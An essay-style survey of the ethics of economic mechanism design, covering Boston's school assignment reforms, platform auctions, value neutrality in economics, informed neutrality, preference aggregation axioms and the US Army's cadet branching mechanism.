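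If the designers helped to set the goal, it makes sense to ask what view of justice it reflects. Hitzig identifies this view as equal opportunity for welfare, a theory that the philosopher Richard Arneson set out in 1989. Roughly, people should start with equally good prospects of getting what they want, and inequalities that result from their own later choices are fair. Prospects are equal only if people are equally able to use them, and strategy-proofness fits this condition well. Payzant told the School Committee that a strategy-proof algorithm "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who strategise badly or not at all.

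Hitzig presents this as the best explanation of the mechanism but grants that others are possible. Respect for entitlements explains it at least as well. Officials preferred deferred acceptance to top trading cycles because they were uneasy about letting families trade priorities. That looks more like respect for entitlements than concern for welfare, since top trading cycles was also strategy-proof and could have given some children a school they liked better. The reform also didn't equalise families' prospects, because a child who lived near a good school kept a better claim to a seat there. It made families more equally able to use whatever prospects they had, which is only part of what Arneson's theory requires.

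The next step borrows the idea of performativity from economic sociology. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that some statements perform actions instead of describing them, as when someone makes a promise by saying "I promise" in the right setting. Sociologists such as Michel Callon argue that economics can similarly help create the behaviour it claims to describe. On Hitzig's account, a mechanism does this by making participants act as the theory assumes. A parent in Boston has to express what she wants as a ranking of schools for one child. The form has no space for a wish that the schools were less segregated, or that her child could go wherever the neighbours' children go.

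This is a fair description of the form, but it applies equally to the form Boston used before 2005, so the switch to deferred acceptance can't have caused what it describes. The switch reduced the strategic skill a family needed. Families acted most like the people in economic models under the old mechanism, where some strategised "like game theorists", as Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues put it. The harm to families who didn't strategise this way was a large part of the economists' case for reform. Designers are hardly forcing game theory on people when they choose a strategy-proof mechanism because many people don't behave as the theory predicts.

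Philosophers distinguish ideal theory, which asks what justice would require if people generally complied with its principles, from non-ideal theory, which starts from existing injustices. Hitzig argues that mechanism design can enact an ideal theory in a place where real injustices exist, which creates a normative gap between the theory of justice built into the mechanism and what justice demands in the actual case. The mechanism's objectives can also drift from the goals policymakers had in mind.

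Boston is a hard test for any ideal theory. A family there can rank schools honestly and still have no good school within reach. In 1974 a federal judge ordered the city to bus children between neighbourhoods for racial balance, and race was a factor in school assignment until 1999. In the years the economists studied, over 80% of students were not white, and between 60% and 80% of those in the main entry grades received free or reduced-price lunches.

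The economists were not solely responsible for the gap. The city removed race from assignment four years before it met them. A strategy-proof mechanism could also have taken race into account, since Abdulkadiroğlu extended the relevant results to systems with racial quotas in 2005. Designers can therefore make a mechanism respond to existing injustice if someone asks them to. Hitzig's criticism applies most strongly to designers who take the existing priorities as given and then call the result fair.

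### Can people still object?

Finally, Hitzig claims that mechanism design may obstruct criticism of a policy and serve as "a technology of depoliticization". Once officials equate fairness with strategy-proofness, a parent's complaint that the schools in her part of the city are worse can seem irrelevant. The economists endorse a mild version of this, writing that transparency helps to move some questions "from the political arena to the technical arena" and clarifies which ones still have to be settled politically. They expected many political questions to remain, because some children will lose out under any mechanism as long as good schools have too few places.

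It would matter little if parents stopped arguing about how to fill in a form, but it would be worrying if they stopped arguing about who gets the good schools. Analysing the mechanism can't show whether that happened. Someone would have to compare what people said at hearings, in newspapers and in court before and after 2005. The little evidence there is suggests that it didn't happen, since Bostonians kept objecting to the assignment system and the city changed it again in 2013.

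The new mechanism probably also gave critics better evidence. Under the old one, the district could announce that about 80% of families had received their first choice. But many of those families had ranked a school first because they thought they could get it, so the figure partly reflected their caution. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suspect that this flattering figure helps explain the old mechanism's popularity with school districts. When families rank schools truthfully, officials and their critics can see which schools parents want and which they avoid.

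This is the best support from Boston for the claim that a mechanism can affect standards, and it concerns the rule that Boston abandoned. That rule encouraged people to judge the system by a statistic that the rule itself had inflated. The reform also changed standards in one respect, because it led officials to believe that a fair system shouldn't penalise honesty. But that gave parents another ground for complaint without removing any. Hitzig may still be right about other places, where officials may be less willing to debate priorities in public. For now, the evidence that mechanisms change behaviour is much stronger than the evidence that they suppress criticism.

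### When the designer has a stake

Boston's economists had nothing obvious to gain from sending one child to a school instead of another, but the designers in Viljoen, Goldenfein and McGuigan's *Design choices* work for digital platforms that profit from their designs. Viljoen and colleagues argue that companies such as Google and Uber use mechanism design to control the people who trade on their platforms, while relying on the field's reputation for serving social welfare.

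That reputation owes a lot to an auction that the economist William Vickrey analysed. Each buyer submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Your best policy is to bid what the item is worth to you, because your bid affects whether you win but not the price you pay. If the top two bids for an advertising slot are $10 and $7, the winner pays $7. But if the auctioneer has learned from earlier auctions that this bidder will go up to $10, it can set a minimum price of $9 and collect $9 instead. A bidder who expects this has a reason to bid less today to keep future minimums down, so the argument for honest bidding no longer holds.

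Google's search auctions use a variant that sells several slots at once and doesn't guarantee honest bidding even without this problem. Viljoen and colleagues cite evidence that buyers in most Google auctions pay the minimum price, which suggests that Google has learned to set that minimum between the two highest bids.

Their other main example is gig work. A ride-hailing company that treats its drivers as independent contractors can't easily order them to a busy part of town, but it can raise the fares there. Viljoen and colleagues cite research suggesting that surge prices reflect predicted demand more than measured demand, and that companies use them to steer drivers. Drivers still choose where to go, but the company controls the information they base that choice on.

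These cases show effects on behaviour and on who gets the money. It is less clear how much of the power comes from mechanism design. Google can set a minimum price of $9 because it has watched billions of auctions and has acted for both buyers and sellers while running the market between them. A small firm with the same knowledge of mechanism design could do little. Viljoen and colleagues acknowledge that market power and the profit motive may explain part of what they describe, but they think the conflict between the field's ideals and its uses is older than the platforms. They cite the American government's 1994 auction of radio spectrum licences. According to the historians Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah, telecommunications companies lobbied for auction designs that favoured them. Viljoen and colleagues also claim that talk of markets and free choice makes this control seem legitimate.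 That is a claim about norms, and they support it more with interpretation than with evidence of what drivers or advertisers believe.

### Marketplaces and transparency

*Markets, market algorithms, and algorithmic bias* (van Basshuysen, 2022) explains how economists came to have this kind of power. They used to see the market as a "spontaneous order", the opposite of something designed. Leonid Hurwicz then taught them to treat institutions as mechanisms that should align people's incentives with social goals. Later economists began to think in terms of marketplaces, made up of infrastructure and algorithms, that a designer can build for a specific purpose. *Market design in an historical perspective, by Basshuysen in J. Economic Methodology* (2022), a post on a market-design blog, calls this account a "pretty sympathetic, modern view".

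Van Basshuysen concludes that the ethical question is now how to design the algorithms, where people used to ask whether markets should reach into some part of life. The new question is more useful in Boston, where nobody proposed to sell school places. But officials who worried about families trading sibling priorities were still asking the old question, because they doubted whether people should be able to trade these priorities at all.

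He also argues that transparency should become a goal of market design. The word can mean several things. Boston's officials used it mostly to mean that they could give parents clear and honest advice about ranking schools. Parents might also want to know whether the district really followed the procedure it had announced, and that is harder to arrange. Möller, in *Transparent matching mechanisms*, examines a model in which each object goes to one person, and calls a mechanism transparent if participants would detect any departure from it. Among strategy-proof mechanisms that are stable or efficient, only dictatorial ones pass. (In assignment problems, the term usually refers to procedures in which people choose in turn from whatever is left.)

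Deferred acceptance fails this strict test but offers some protection. Möller shows that announcing deferred acceptance is equivalent to committing to stability, whereas announcing an efficient mechanism often fails to commit the authority to efficiency. A family that loses a seat to a child with lower priority can bring that specific complaint to the district, but it is much harder to notice that a mutually beneficial trade among thousands of students never took place. Boston's officials rejected top trading cycles because of sibling priorities, but their choice may also have made it easier for parents to check the district's work.

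## Can a designer stay neutral between ethical views?

Boston's economists explained the consequences of choosing between two mechanisms and left the decision to officials. Economists had a justification for this restraint long before any of them designed a school match. In his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that economics is "entirely neutral between ends". In his view, economists take people's aims as given and study how people pursue them when they lack the means to achieve them all.

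Robbins imagined a community devoted to sensual pleasure that a preacher like Savonarola converts to asceticism. The rent of vineyards falls, and the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches rises. An economist can explain both changes with the same theory as before, which doesn't imply that either way of life is better. Robbins treated minimum wages in the same way. He was sure they caused unemployment, but he denied that an economist could call them uneconomical if a society thought the gain worth the loss.

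He also proposed a committee made up of Jeremy Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. They would probably never agree on whether it is ethical to charge interest. But they should at least manage a majority report, "with Lenin perhaps dissenting", on what happens when a state regulates the discount rate.

On this view, economists can still help people choose by telling them which aims are compatible. Robbins gave the example of a government that wants both stable prices and stable exchange rates, which it can't have while conditions abroad change at a different pace. Arrow's theorem similarly shows that no voting rule can meet all five of his conditions.

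### Where values get in

Scarantino writes in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* that the value-free conception of economics Robbins championed is still widely, though not universally, accepted. Robbins defended it with Max Weber's view that a scholar can study the means to an end without judging the end. He also relied on the principle, usually credited to David Hume, that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

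In *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, Mongin (2008) replies that neither argument supports the conclusion. Under Hume's principle, economists can't derive a value judgment from facts alone, but they can combine facts with a value judgment and work out what follows. Borrowing a comparison from the philosopher Charles Pigden, Mongin points out that nobody can derive a conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them, which is hardly a reason to exclude hedgehogs from zoology.

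Mongin's reply to Weber matters more to a designer, because it is about what happens when a client asks for advice. Suppose a politician asks only for a better way to levy taxes while keeping the budget balanced. An economist can't calculate anything until someone has ranked the possible results, including all the trade-offs between them, so the economist ends up constructing the ranking. Even a client with definite aims rarely has a complete ranking, so the economist fills the gaps with principles such as transitivity. Mongin thinks each of these additions is arguably a value judgment.

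Few clients would object to transitivity in their own preferences. But transitivity in a group's ranking is part of collective rationality, one of Arrow's five conditions, and a group that insists on it has to give up at least one of the others. A designer who assumes transitivity without saying so has already made part of that choice for the group.

Cheng Li (2019), in *Morality and value neutrality in economics*, argues for a narrower kind of neutrality. On his view, economists' advice has the form "if you want this, then you should do that", and they can be neutral only once somebody has specified the goal. *Ethics and the Science of Economics* (2011) argues that even this kind of analysis tends to introduce a goal of its own, because an economist who ignores what people want and looks for the cheapest way to get it is implicitly treating wealth as the goal.

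### The social welfare function

Abram Bergson in 1938 and Paul Samuelson in 1947 offered a way to make the "if" explicit. A social welfare function assigns a number to every possible state of society, with higher numbers for better states. If only individual welfare counts, the function has the form $W(U_1, \ldots, U_n)$, where $U_i$ is the welfare of person $i$. Suppose one policy gives each of two people a welfare of 10, and another gives them 5 and 20. A function that adds up welfare ranks the second policy higher, by 25 to 20. A function that counts only the worse-off person's welfare ranks the first higher, by 10 to 5. An economist can work out the best policy under either function without endorsing that function.

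In the modest version of this approach, somebody else supplies $W$ and the economist maximises it. Bergson and Samuelson took a less modest view. Mongin points out that Bergson called even the Pareto principle a "value proposition". Bergson also had reservations about Robbins's demand that economists take a community's values as data, and thought they should study those values as well. According to *Individualism and Ethics* (Backhouse, Baujard and Nishizawa, 2021), Samuelson consistently held that judgments about welfare need ethical assumptions.

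*Power and Market*, a defence of free markets, lists the social welfare function among the devices economists use to slip unanalysed ethical statements into their deductions. This may be a fair criticism of economists who pick a function because it is easy to maximise, but it is an odd one to make of Bergson, whose stated aim was to write the value judgments down precisely. The more practical difficulty is that officials don't have a social welfare function to give a designer. Most could say that they want a fair result, but would struggle to say how much efficiency they would give up for it.

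### Li's proposal

Li's informed neutrality is a response to officials like these. He begins with a simple model that has a set $D$ of feasible designs, a set $C$ of consequences, and a function $f: D \to C$ that gives the consequence of each design. A consequence is a full state of affairs, so for a market in carbon permits it includes the temperature of the earth in two thousand years. A second function, $v: C \to J$, assigns each consequence an overall judgment from a set $J$. The overall judgment of a design $d$ is then $v(f(d))$.

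Economists usually fill in $v$ with preference utilitarianism. This theory holds that only individual welfare matters, that welfare consists in getting what one prefers, and that the best design maximizes total preference satisfaction. Li argues that designers shouldn't rely on this theory alone because it isn't obviously true, though he doesn't try to refute it. In a survey of 99 leading philosophy departments, only 24% of respondents accepted consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes preference utilitarianism.

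Li's examples are more persuasive than the poll. When a desperate person sells something at a terrible price, both sides prefer the sale to no sale, so a preference utilitarian has trouble explaining what is wrong with driving a hard bargain. When Pope Leo X sold indulgences to rebuild St Peter's Basilica, buyer and seller both got what they wanted, but the sale changed what an indulgence meant. Li also imagines a university that can predict which courses its students would choose. He thinks it would still be worth letting them choose, even if they ended up with much the same courses. If he is right, the verdict depends on the procedure as well as its consequences, and $v$ must take both as inputs, so $v: D \times C \to J$.

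Preference utilitarians can answer some of this by including people's preferences about social norms in the model. Li accepts this, but the theory then loses much of the simplicity that made it attractive. He also has a political reason for not relying on the theory. Many officials aren't preference utilitarians, and those who are still have to justify their decisions to people who aren't.

A designer might conclude from this that the job is to study $f$ and keep quiet about $v$. Li thinks that silence is impossible. There are far too many possible designs to examine them all, so designers need some idea of what would make one good. If they have no explicit criteria, they will fall back on familiar ones such as revenue. He therefore adds a set $I$ of intermediate judgments:

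$$f: D \to C, \qquad g: D \times C \to I, \qquad v: I \to J$$

An intermediate judgment records the features of a design that are relevant to ethical theories. In one of Li's examples, a design "maximizes welfare and respects individual liberty, but does not preserve privacy". An overall judgment says whether to adopt the design, all things considered. The verdict on $d$ is now $v(g(d, f(d)))$. Market designers study $f$ and learn enough ethics to know which features are relevant to reasonable theories, so they can define $g$ and $I$ precisely. Officials, the people affected or ethicists supply $v$.

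Li illustrates the difference with an invented conversation about an auction. An official expects bidder A to value the item more than bidder B does. A utilitarian adviser suggests raising revenue by favouring B, so that A would have to bid $110 to beat a $100 bid from B. The official calls this unfair, and the adviser replies that fairness is irrelevant. A second adviser, who practises informed neutrality, explains that the rule is unfair in that it treats equal bids unequally, but fairer in that it brings the bidders' expected gains closer together. This adviser then asks which kinds of fairness matter to the official.

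### A neutral report on voting rules

Suppose a city asks a designer how to elect its mayor. Under informed neutrality, the designer would report the properties of each voting rule without recommending one. The report might compare plurality, instant runoff, the Borda count and Copeland's method, which elects the candidate who wins the most one-on-one contests.

| Property | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
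|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elects the Condorcet winner if there is one | No | No | No | Yes |
| Never elects a candidate who loses every one-on-one contest | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elects any candidate with more than half the first places | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Never gives a group of voters a better result for staying at home | Yes | No | Yes | No, with four or more candidates |

The city will need examples to understand the entries. A's plurality win in the 55-voter election illustrates the second row. Five voters are enough to show Borda's failure in the third row. If three rank the candidates A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, B wins by 7 points to 6, although three of the five voters rank A first.

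Alaska's special election illustrates the last row. On the counts given earlier, about 34,000 people ranked Palin first and Begich second. If 5,200 of them had stayed at home, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have beaten Peltola. Because they voted, Peltola, their last choice, won instead of Begich, their second.

The best-known axioms wouldn't help the city much because, ties aside, all four rules satisfy anonymity and neutrality and violate independence. The designer has to look for properties on which the rules differ, and there are a great many.

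### Choosing the properties

The table contains no recommendation, but the designer could easily turn it into one by leaving out a row, and every remaining entry would still be true. Without the last row, Copeland's method scores three out of three and no other rule scores more than two. If the first row is left out instead, all four rules score two out of three.

In Li's model, $v$ takes only intermediate judgments as its input, so two designs with the same judgments must get the same verdict, however else they differ. A designer who leaves a property out of $I$ therefore gives it no weight, which is the kind of decision Li wanted designers to leave to others.

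He can reply that the choice of properties needn't depend on a designer's taste. On his account, a plausible criterion is coherent, survives sustained reflection and roughly fits people's intuitions. It also matters whether officials and the people affected care about it, which researchers can learn through observation and experiments. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) suggests also looking for criteria in the history of the institution that the designer wants to reform. That history can reveal goals that officials have trouble stating, and a reformer who keeps as much of the old institution as possible is less likely to impose new goals. But the framework is meant for legitimate objectives, so somebody still has to judge which old goals are legitimate.

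*Minimalist Market Design* also gives an important role to full characterizations, which are proofs that only one rule has a certain list of properties. May's theorem about majority rule is an example. Such a proof is harder to slant than a table, because officials can see exactly what accepting the whole list commits them to, and that they must reject something on it if they dislike the result. It does not protect against a badly chosen list.

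I would be unfair to hold Li to a standard that no adviser could meet.

A report has to leave most things out, but a published list of properties at least lets critics check what was included. They can ask why the list omits participation far more easily than they can find a value judgment in a finished recommendation.

### Which views count as reasonable

Li promises neutrality only between reasonable views, and he admits that "reasonable" is hard to define. His definition, which borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, is roughly that a reasonable theory organises recognised values into an intelligible whole, gives some priority over others when they conflict, and changes in response to good reasons.

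These tests exclude fewer views than one might expect. John Stuart Mill wanted educated people to have extra votes, and his view passes all three. Yet every rule in the table gives each voter the same weight, so his view is left out of the report without any mention. Li could answer that officials and voters no longer favor Mill's proposal. That is a good reason to omit it to save space, but it makes the list depend on local opinion, and a designer in Mill's time might have had to include extra votes for graduates.

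Designers exclude some preferences on moral grounds. Li observes that economists who study online platforms tend to regard racial discrimination as regrettable and don't treat racist preferences as equally worthy of satisfaction. Most people would agree, but this is still a moral position, and a designer who takes it should defend it as one rather than claim to be neutral.

### What is easy to formalise

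The table shows whether a rule can violate an axiom, but not how often it does. Instant runoff gets a "No" in the first row, although it rarely missed the Condorcet winner in the recounts of American elections. Li has a good answer to this, because his designers also study $f$ and can report how often each failure happens and how much harm it does.

Values that nobody has formalised are more of a problem. Li acknowledges that designers don't yet know how to state some of the ethically relevant features of markets, and he lists exploitation, privacy, simplicity and liberty as subjects for further work. His own dialogue shows how a discussion can neglect such a value. The official mentions that bidder A needs the item for a medical device that would cure his chronic illness, but then changes the subject to privacy, and neither adviser returns to the illness. A's need may have been the most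 important fact about the auction, yet the discussion ends without anyone defining it.

Designers can sometimes protect a value without defining it. Stanford's economics department has its graduate students choose offices in turn rather than auctioning the offices, although an auction would show who wants each one most. Li suggests that banning payments is enough to protect the egalitarian norms of a shared office. A city could likewise protect public trust without first agreeing on a theory of it, by requiring that its election staff be able to count the ballots by hand.

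### How the list affects the chooser

Even a complete and accurate report can steer its reader. Readers may pay more attention to the properties listed first, and a name such as "independence of irrelevant alternatives" makes a contested condition sound like common sense. Li compares officials to participants in a market, who need a well-designed language for reporting what they want. The comparison is apt, but it should also worry him, because officials who can express their aims only by choosing among listed axioms are in much the same position as Boston's parents with their school forms. This is part of Hitzig's concern about depoliticisation.

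The officials have one advantage over the parents because they can respond to the designer. Li's neutral adviser asks questions and changes his analysis when the official raises something new. A city council can likewise ask for another row. This works best when the officials know enough to notice what is missing, but they probably hired a designer because they lacked that knowledge.

Refusing to recommend anything can also affect the outcome. If the council finds the table too hard to interpret, it may keep its current rule, which in most American cities is plurality. The result is then the same as if the council had chosen plurality, even though the designer never argued for it.

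### Can an axiom be neutral?

So far the designer's bias has come from selecting and presenting the axioms, but it may also lie in the axioms themselves. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) give reasons to doubt that two of Arrow's assumptions are neutral, in the sense that people with different values could all accept them as requirements. In their version, independence of irrelevant alternatives requires a planner to ignore what people think of options that aren't on the menu. Menu independence, which Arrow assumed without listing it, requires that removing an option from the menu never change how the remaining ones compare.

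In an example from the economist David Pearce, a planner has to choose between $x$ and $y$ for five kindergarten children, and four of the five prefer $x$. With only that information, $x$ looks better. But under $x$ each of the four gets 1,001 toys and the fifth child dies of an illness, while under $y$ the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth child is cured. To see how much is at stake for each child, the planner can compare $x$ and $y$ with other conceivable outcomes, such as one in which the first child dies. Independence rules out this comparison because those outcomes aren't available.

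Peitler and Schlag therefore weaken one assumption at a time, while still requiring the planner to be rational, respect unanimous preferences and treat people anonymously. Each version leads to a single rule if there are enough possible options. Both rules use people's choices between lotteries to measure how strongly they prefer one option to another. They then scale each person's utilities from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, and add them up across people. The rules differ in which options set the scale: the menu-contingent rule, which keeps independence, uses only the options on the menu, while the setting-contingent rule, which keeps menu independence, uses every possible option.

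The two rules disagree about the kindergarten. If $x$ and $y$ are the only options, each child's favourite gets 1 and the other gets 0, so $x$ wins by 4 to 1 and the fifth child dies. If the scale instead runs from a child's own death (0) to having 1,001 toys (1), $x$ still scores 4, but $y$ gives every child almost 1 and scores nearly 5. So one of the two rules that Peitler and Schlag recommend selects $x$, the answer their opening example was supposed to discredit.

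The rules can also give different results on ordinary policy. Peitler and Schlag describe a monopolist who charges students $20 and adults $35, but would charge everyone $30 if the government banned separate prices. A ban would cut the students' total consumer surplus (the value they get beyond what they pay) from $10,000 to $2,500 and raise the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000. Adding up the dollars favours the ban. On the setting-contingent scale, a student falls from 0.25 to about 0.06 and an adult rises from 0.25 to about 0.33, so the rule favours separate prices if the groups are the same size. If 40% of the customers are students, the setting-contingent rule still favours separate prices, by 0.25 to 0.22 per person, but the menu-contingent rule favours the ban by 60% to 40%, because with two options it only counts how many people prefer each one.

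Peitler and Schlag say openly that each of their rules rests on a normative judgment about what is allowed to matter. They also warn that a planner who could tailor the context to each application could justify almost any social choice. To prevent this, they recommend choosing between their two rules, and suggest the menu-contingent one for bargaining and the setting-contingent one for public policy. This removes most of the planner's freedom, but somebody still has to decide whether a dispute over prices is a bargain between two groups or a matter of public policy.

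A designer can still report on axioms neutrally. Whether a rule satisfies independence is a question of fact, and people who disagree about the kindergarten can agree on the answer. But requiring a rule to satisfy independence settles whether the fifth child's illness can count. A designer who follows Li can calculate the result under both scales and explain what each one ignores. But whoever runs the rule has to use one scale, and should commit to it before learning what people prefer. Otherwise, choosing the scale gives a planner the same kind of power that a committee chair has when setting the order of the votes.

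## Should designers leave the choice to policymakers?

Li's informed neutrality leaves the judgment of a rule to someone other than the designer, and public officials are the obvious candidates. They usually have the legal power to adopt the rule, and they can lose their jobs over it. In Boston, for example, voters elect the mayor, the mayor appoints the School Committee, and the committee decides how to assign children to schools. A family that dislikes the priorities can complain to these officials and vote against the mayor, but it has no such power over an academic economist who designs the rule.

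Economists also have no special standing on questions of value, such as whether families should be able to trade sibling priorities. If nobody involved is an expert on that question, the person with the mandate seems the right one to answer it. This argument works even if officials aren't especially wise, as long as they understand what they are choosing and choose for the public's benefit rather than their own.

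### Counsel for officials

In *On the Concept of Social Welfare* (1954), Bergson asked whom a welfare economist should advise. His preferred answer was a citizen, whom the economist counsels on the basis of that citizen's own values. He also described another possible client, an official who sets private values aside and wants only to carry out the citizens' values, as combined by some rule for collective decisions. He thought this possibility might explain why Arrow's theorem mattered, since no rule that meets Arrow's conditions can supply the ranking this official needs.

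An official with a public purpose and no personal agenda would be an ideal client for a designer. But the official can't choose a rule by consulting the citizens' values, because combining those values already requires a rule. The official has to bring in a value judgment from somewhere else or hand the choice back to the designer.

James Buchanan, an American economist who helped found the study of politicians as people with interests of their own, doubted that such clients exist. In his 1986 Nobel lecture, he credited the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell with warning economists to stop giving advice as if a benevolent despot employed them, and to look at the structure in which politicians make decisions. His objection is especially strong for voting rules, because legislators who vote on an electoral law are deciding how to count the votes for their own seats, whereas a tax may affect them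 only a little, as taxpayers.

### Minimalist market design

Tayfun Sönmez, an economist at Boston College who was one of the four advisers on Boston's 2005 redesign, has turned deference into a method. In *Minimalist Market Design*, the designer first finds out what the people responsible for an institution want it to achieve. The designer then looks for where the current rules fail those aims and changes only what causes the failure, an approach Sönmez compares to surgery.

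Sönmez began using this method in the late 1990s, when he was a junior economist whom nobody had hired to reform anything. He reasoned that officials would listen to him only if his proposal served aims they already had. He also gives a reason for caution, from the writer G. K. Chesterton. A reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road shouldn't remove it until he finds out why somebody put it there. An old rule may likewise reflect knowledge or compromises that nobody wrote down.

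Sönmez asks designers to serve only legitimate aims. An early draft of *Minimalist Market Design* counts an aim as legitimate if democratically elected officials have stated or implied it in public. In the later version, the test is whether people can discuss the aim openly, and the framework is largely meant for institutions run by honest, elected officials who want to improve them. This avoids Buchanan's objection mostly by excluding the officials to whom it applies. That is a reasonable limit on a method, but designers still have to work out which officials are honest.

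### Assigning cadets to Army branches

Sönmez's work for the US Army shows the method from start to finish. Each autumn the military academy at West Point assigns its final-year cadets to branches such as Infantry, Aviation and Military Intelligence. Before 2006 the cadets chose in order of their performance ranking, which was strategy-proof and suited an organisation that values hierarchy. But the Army was losing too many junior officers, so starting with the Class of 2006 it let cadets improve their chances at a branch by offering to serve three years more than the usual five. Many senior officers disliked letting a low-ranked cadet get a branch this way, so as a compromise the offer counted only for the last quarter of the places.

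As *Minimalist Market Design* explains, the new procedure had two faults. First, suppose a branch has eight places and exactly eight cadets want it. The six with the highest rank get in on rank alone. The seventh has offered to serve longer and the eighth hasn't. Both get in, but the seventh owes the Army three extra years, while the eighth, who ranked lower, owes no extra years. The second fault was in the form, on which cadets ranked the branches and separately marked those for which they would serve longer. Cadets couldn't use it to report, for example, that they preferred five years in Military Intelligence to eight in Infantry, but eight in Infantry to five anywhere else.

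In 2011 Tobias Switzer, then a major in the Air Force, proposed a remedy in his master's thesis. Cadets would rank combinations of branch and length of service, and every branch would fill all of its places by giving priority to cadets who offered to serve longer. Sönmez liked the new rankings but thought the priority rule went too far, because he saw nothing wrong with limiting it to a quarter of the places. He didn't know why the Army had set that limit, but he assumed it had a reason. Army officers dismissed Switzer's plan, and Switzer and Sönmez then designed a mechanism that kept the limit.

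The Army didn't adopt that one either. The faults affected only about 2% of cadets, and officers could correct the most visible cases by hand. The Army then made things worse for the Class of 2020. It had each branch sort cadets into three tiers, and cadets could move ahead of others in their tier by offering to serve three extra years. The offer now counted towards every place in the branch, but the Army still required the extra years for at most a quarter of those places, so cadets could gain priority by offering years that they might never have to serve. West Point held a rehearsal so that cadets could see the likely results and revise their choices. An officer told the Army's news service that he didn't know "what 21-year-olds will do with that information".

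After that the Army asked for help. According to *Mechanism Design meets Priority Design* (2021), its reforms had aimed to keep officers longer, match talent to branches and build trust. Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez turned these aims into axioms and showed that the axioms determine the mechanism. West Point first used it for the Class of 2021, and the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains officers at civilian universities, adopted it too.

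The Army still had to decide how far an offer of longer service should raise a cadet's priority. This choice can have large effects. Ostrovsky and Pathak (2024), in *Working Group Report*, chart simulations for the Class of 2021 with three quarters of the places open to such offers. About 65 cadets would have owed the extra years under a less flexible version of the policy and about 120 under a more flexible one. No one can work out mathematically which number is better, but the Army is well placed to judge how many experienced officers it needs.

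This is a favourable case for deference. The Army is a single client with fairly clear aims, and it had noticed that something was wrong. Even so, Sönmez had to judge for himself what was broken. ROTC's old procedure reserved the last 35% of the places in each branch for cadets in the lower half of the ranking who were willing to serve longer, because ROTC's leaders didn't want weaker cadets confined to unpopular branches. As a result, cadets ranked between roughly the top 20% and the top 50% couldn't get into Aviation, and some had a reason to lower their own grades. Sönmez proposed replacing the quota, even though it served an aim officials had. He was probably right to, but a stricter minimalist could have called the quota a policy choice and left it alone, as Sönmez did with West Point's limit.

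### Boston's walk zones

Deference to policymakers can fail if they don't know what effect their instructions have. In 1999 the Boston School Committee had to settle a dispute between people who wanted children to attend schools near home and people who wanted families to have a wider choice. Until then, children who lived within walking distance of a school had priority for all of its seats, and the committee cut this to half. Superintendent Payzant wrote in a memorandum that the remaining seats would be open to students from outside the walk zone, and newspapers described the split as a delicate compromise.

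The memorandum didn't specify which half to fill first. The order matters, as a small example shows. Suppose a school has eight seats, reserves four for local children, and gets sixteen applicants, eight of them local. A lottery gives the local children the odd numbers from 1 to 15 and the others the even numbers from 2 to 16, and lower numbers are admitted first. If no one had priority, the children with numbers 1 to 8 would get in, and four of them would be local.

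If the district fills the open seats first, they go to the children with numbers 1 to 4, two of whom are local. The reserved seats then go to the next four local children, who have numbers 5, 7, 9 and 11. Six of the eight children admitted are local.

If the district fills the reserved seats first, they go to the local children with numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7. The open seats then go to the children with the lowest remaining numbers, 2, 4, 6 and 8, none of whom is local. The school admits the same eight children as it would with no priority.

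| How the district fills the eight seats | Local children | Others |
|---|---|---|
| No seats reserved | 4 | 4 |
| Four reserved seats, then four open | 4 | 4 |
| Two reserved, four open, two reserved | 5 | 3 |
| Four open seats, then four reserved | 6 | 2 |
| All eight seats reserved | 8 | 0 |

When Boston adopted deferred acceptance in 2005, it filled the seats reserved for walk-zone children first, apparently by accident. Its software team treated each school as two schools, one for each half of the seats. The algorithm requires a ranking from every student, so the programmers had to specify which half a student would rather attend, even though students don't care because both halves are in the same building. The programmers put the walk-zone half first, and local children with good lottery numbers used up the reserved seats.

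In the example above, reversing the order moves the school halfway from no local priority to full local priority. In Boston, it covered almost three quarters of that range, according to *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2013). The published version of the study, *Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018), found that changing the order had about as large an effect as changing the number of reserved seats. So the programmers had unknowingly made a decision about as important as the one the School Committee had argued over in public.

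Sönmez and his frequent co-author Parag Pathak, who had advised on the 2005 redesign, also missed the error for years. *Minimalist Market Design* explains that they assumed a school's way of selecting students reflected the policy that officials wanted, so they saw no reason to interfere. Their deference helped keep the error in place. They looked again only after January 2012, when Mayor Thomas Menino promised a plan that would send more children to schools near home. Because deferred acceptance is strategy-proof, they could treat the families' rankings as sincere and rerun the assignment with different priorities. The half-and-half policy gave nearly the same results as a policy with no walk zones.

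### The 2013 reform

The city was already arguing about school assignment when it learned of this finding. A 27-member advisory committee was looking for a new plan, and the city held more than 70 public meetings. People at these meetings had noticed that local children were getting the reserved seats at popular schools, about half the total, but almost none of the open ones. By January 2013, when the economists presented their explanation for this pattern, the committee was leaning towards a plan that would give each family its own list of schools based on its address.

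The economists recommended filling the open seats first, which would have restored the 1999 compromise. District staff worried that this would give local children too much advantage once the lists were also based on addresses, so they proposed the intermediate order in the third row of the table. Supporters of wider choice opposed any change, and the advisory committee asked to keep the existing arrangement until someone could study it further. Sönmez suspects that some of them liked a policy that looked like a concession to neighbourhoods but wasn't one. He and Pathak then told the School Committee that the city had so far misled families by mistake, but would be misleading them deliberately if it continued.

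Superintendent Carol Johnson agreed with their analysis of the problem but rejected their solution. In March 2013 she recommended abolishing the walk-zone priority, because people believed it helped children attend schools near home when it didn't. The School Committee agreed and adopted the address-based lists.

Boston's officials made their own decision here. They used what they had learned from the economists to choose an option the economists hadn't proposed, which is how deference should work. But from 2005 to 2013 the city had used a neighbourhood policy that no official had chosen. Anyone who defended the rule in those years by citing the School Committee's authority would have been defending a decision the committee never made.

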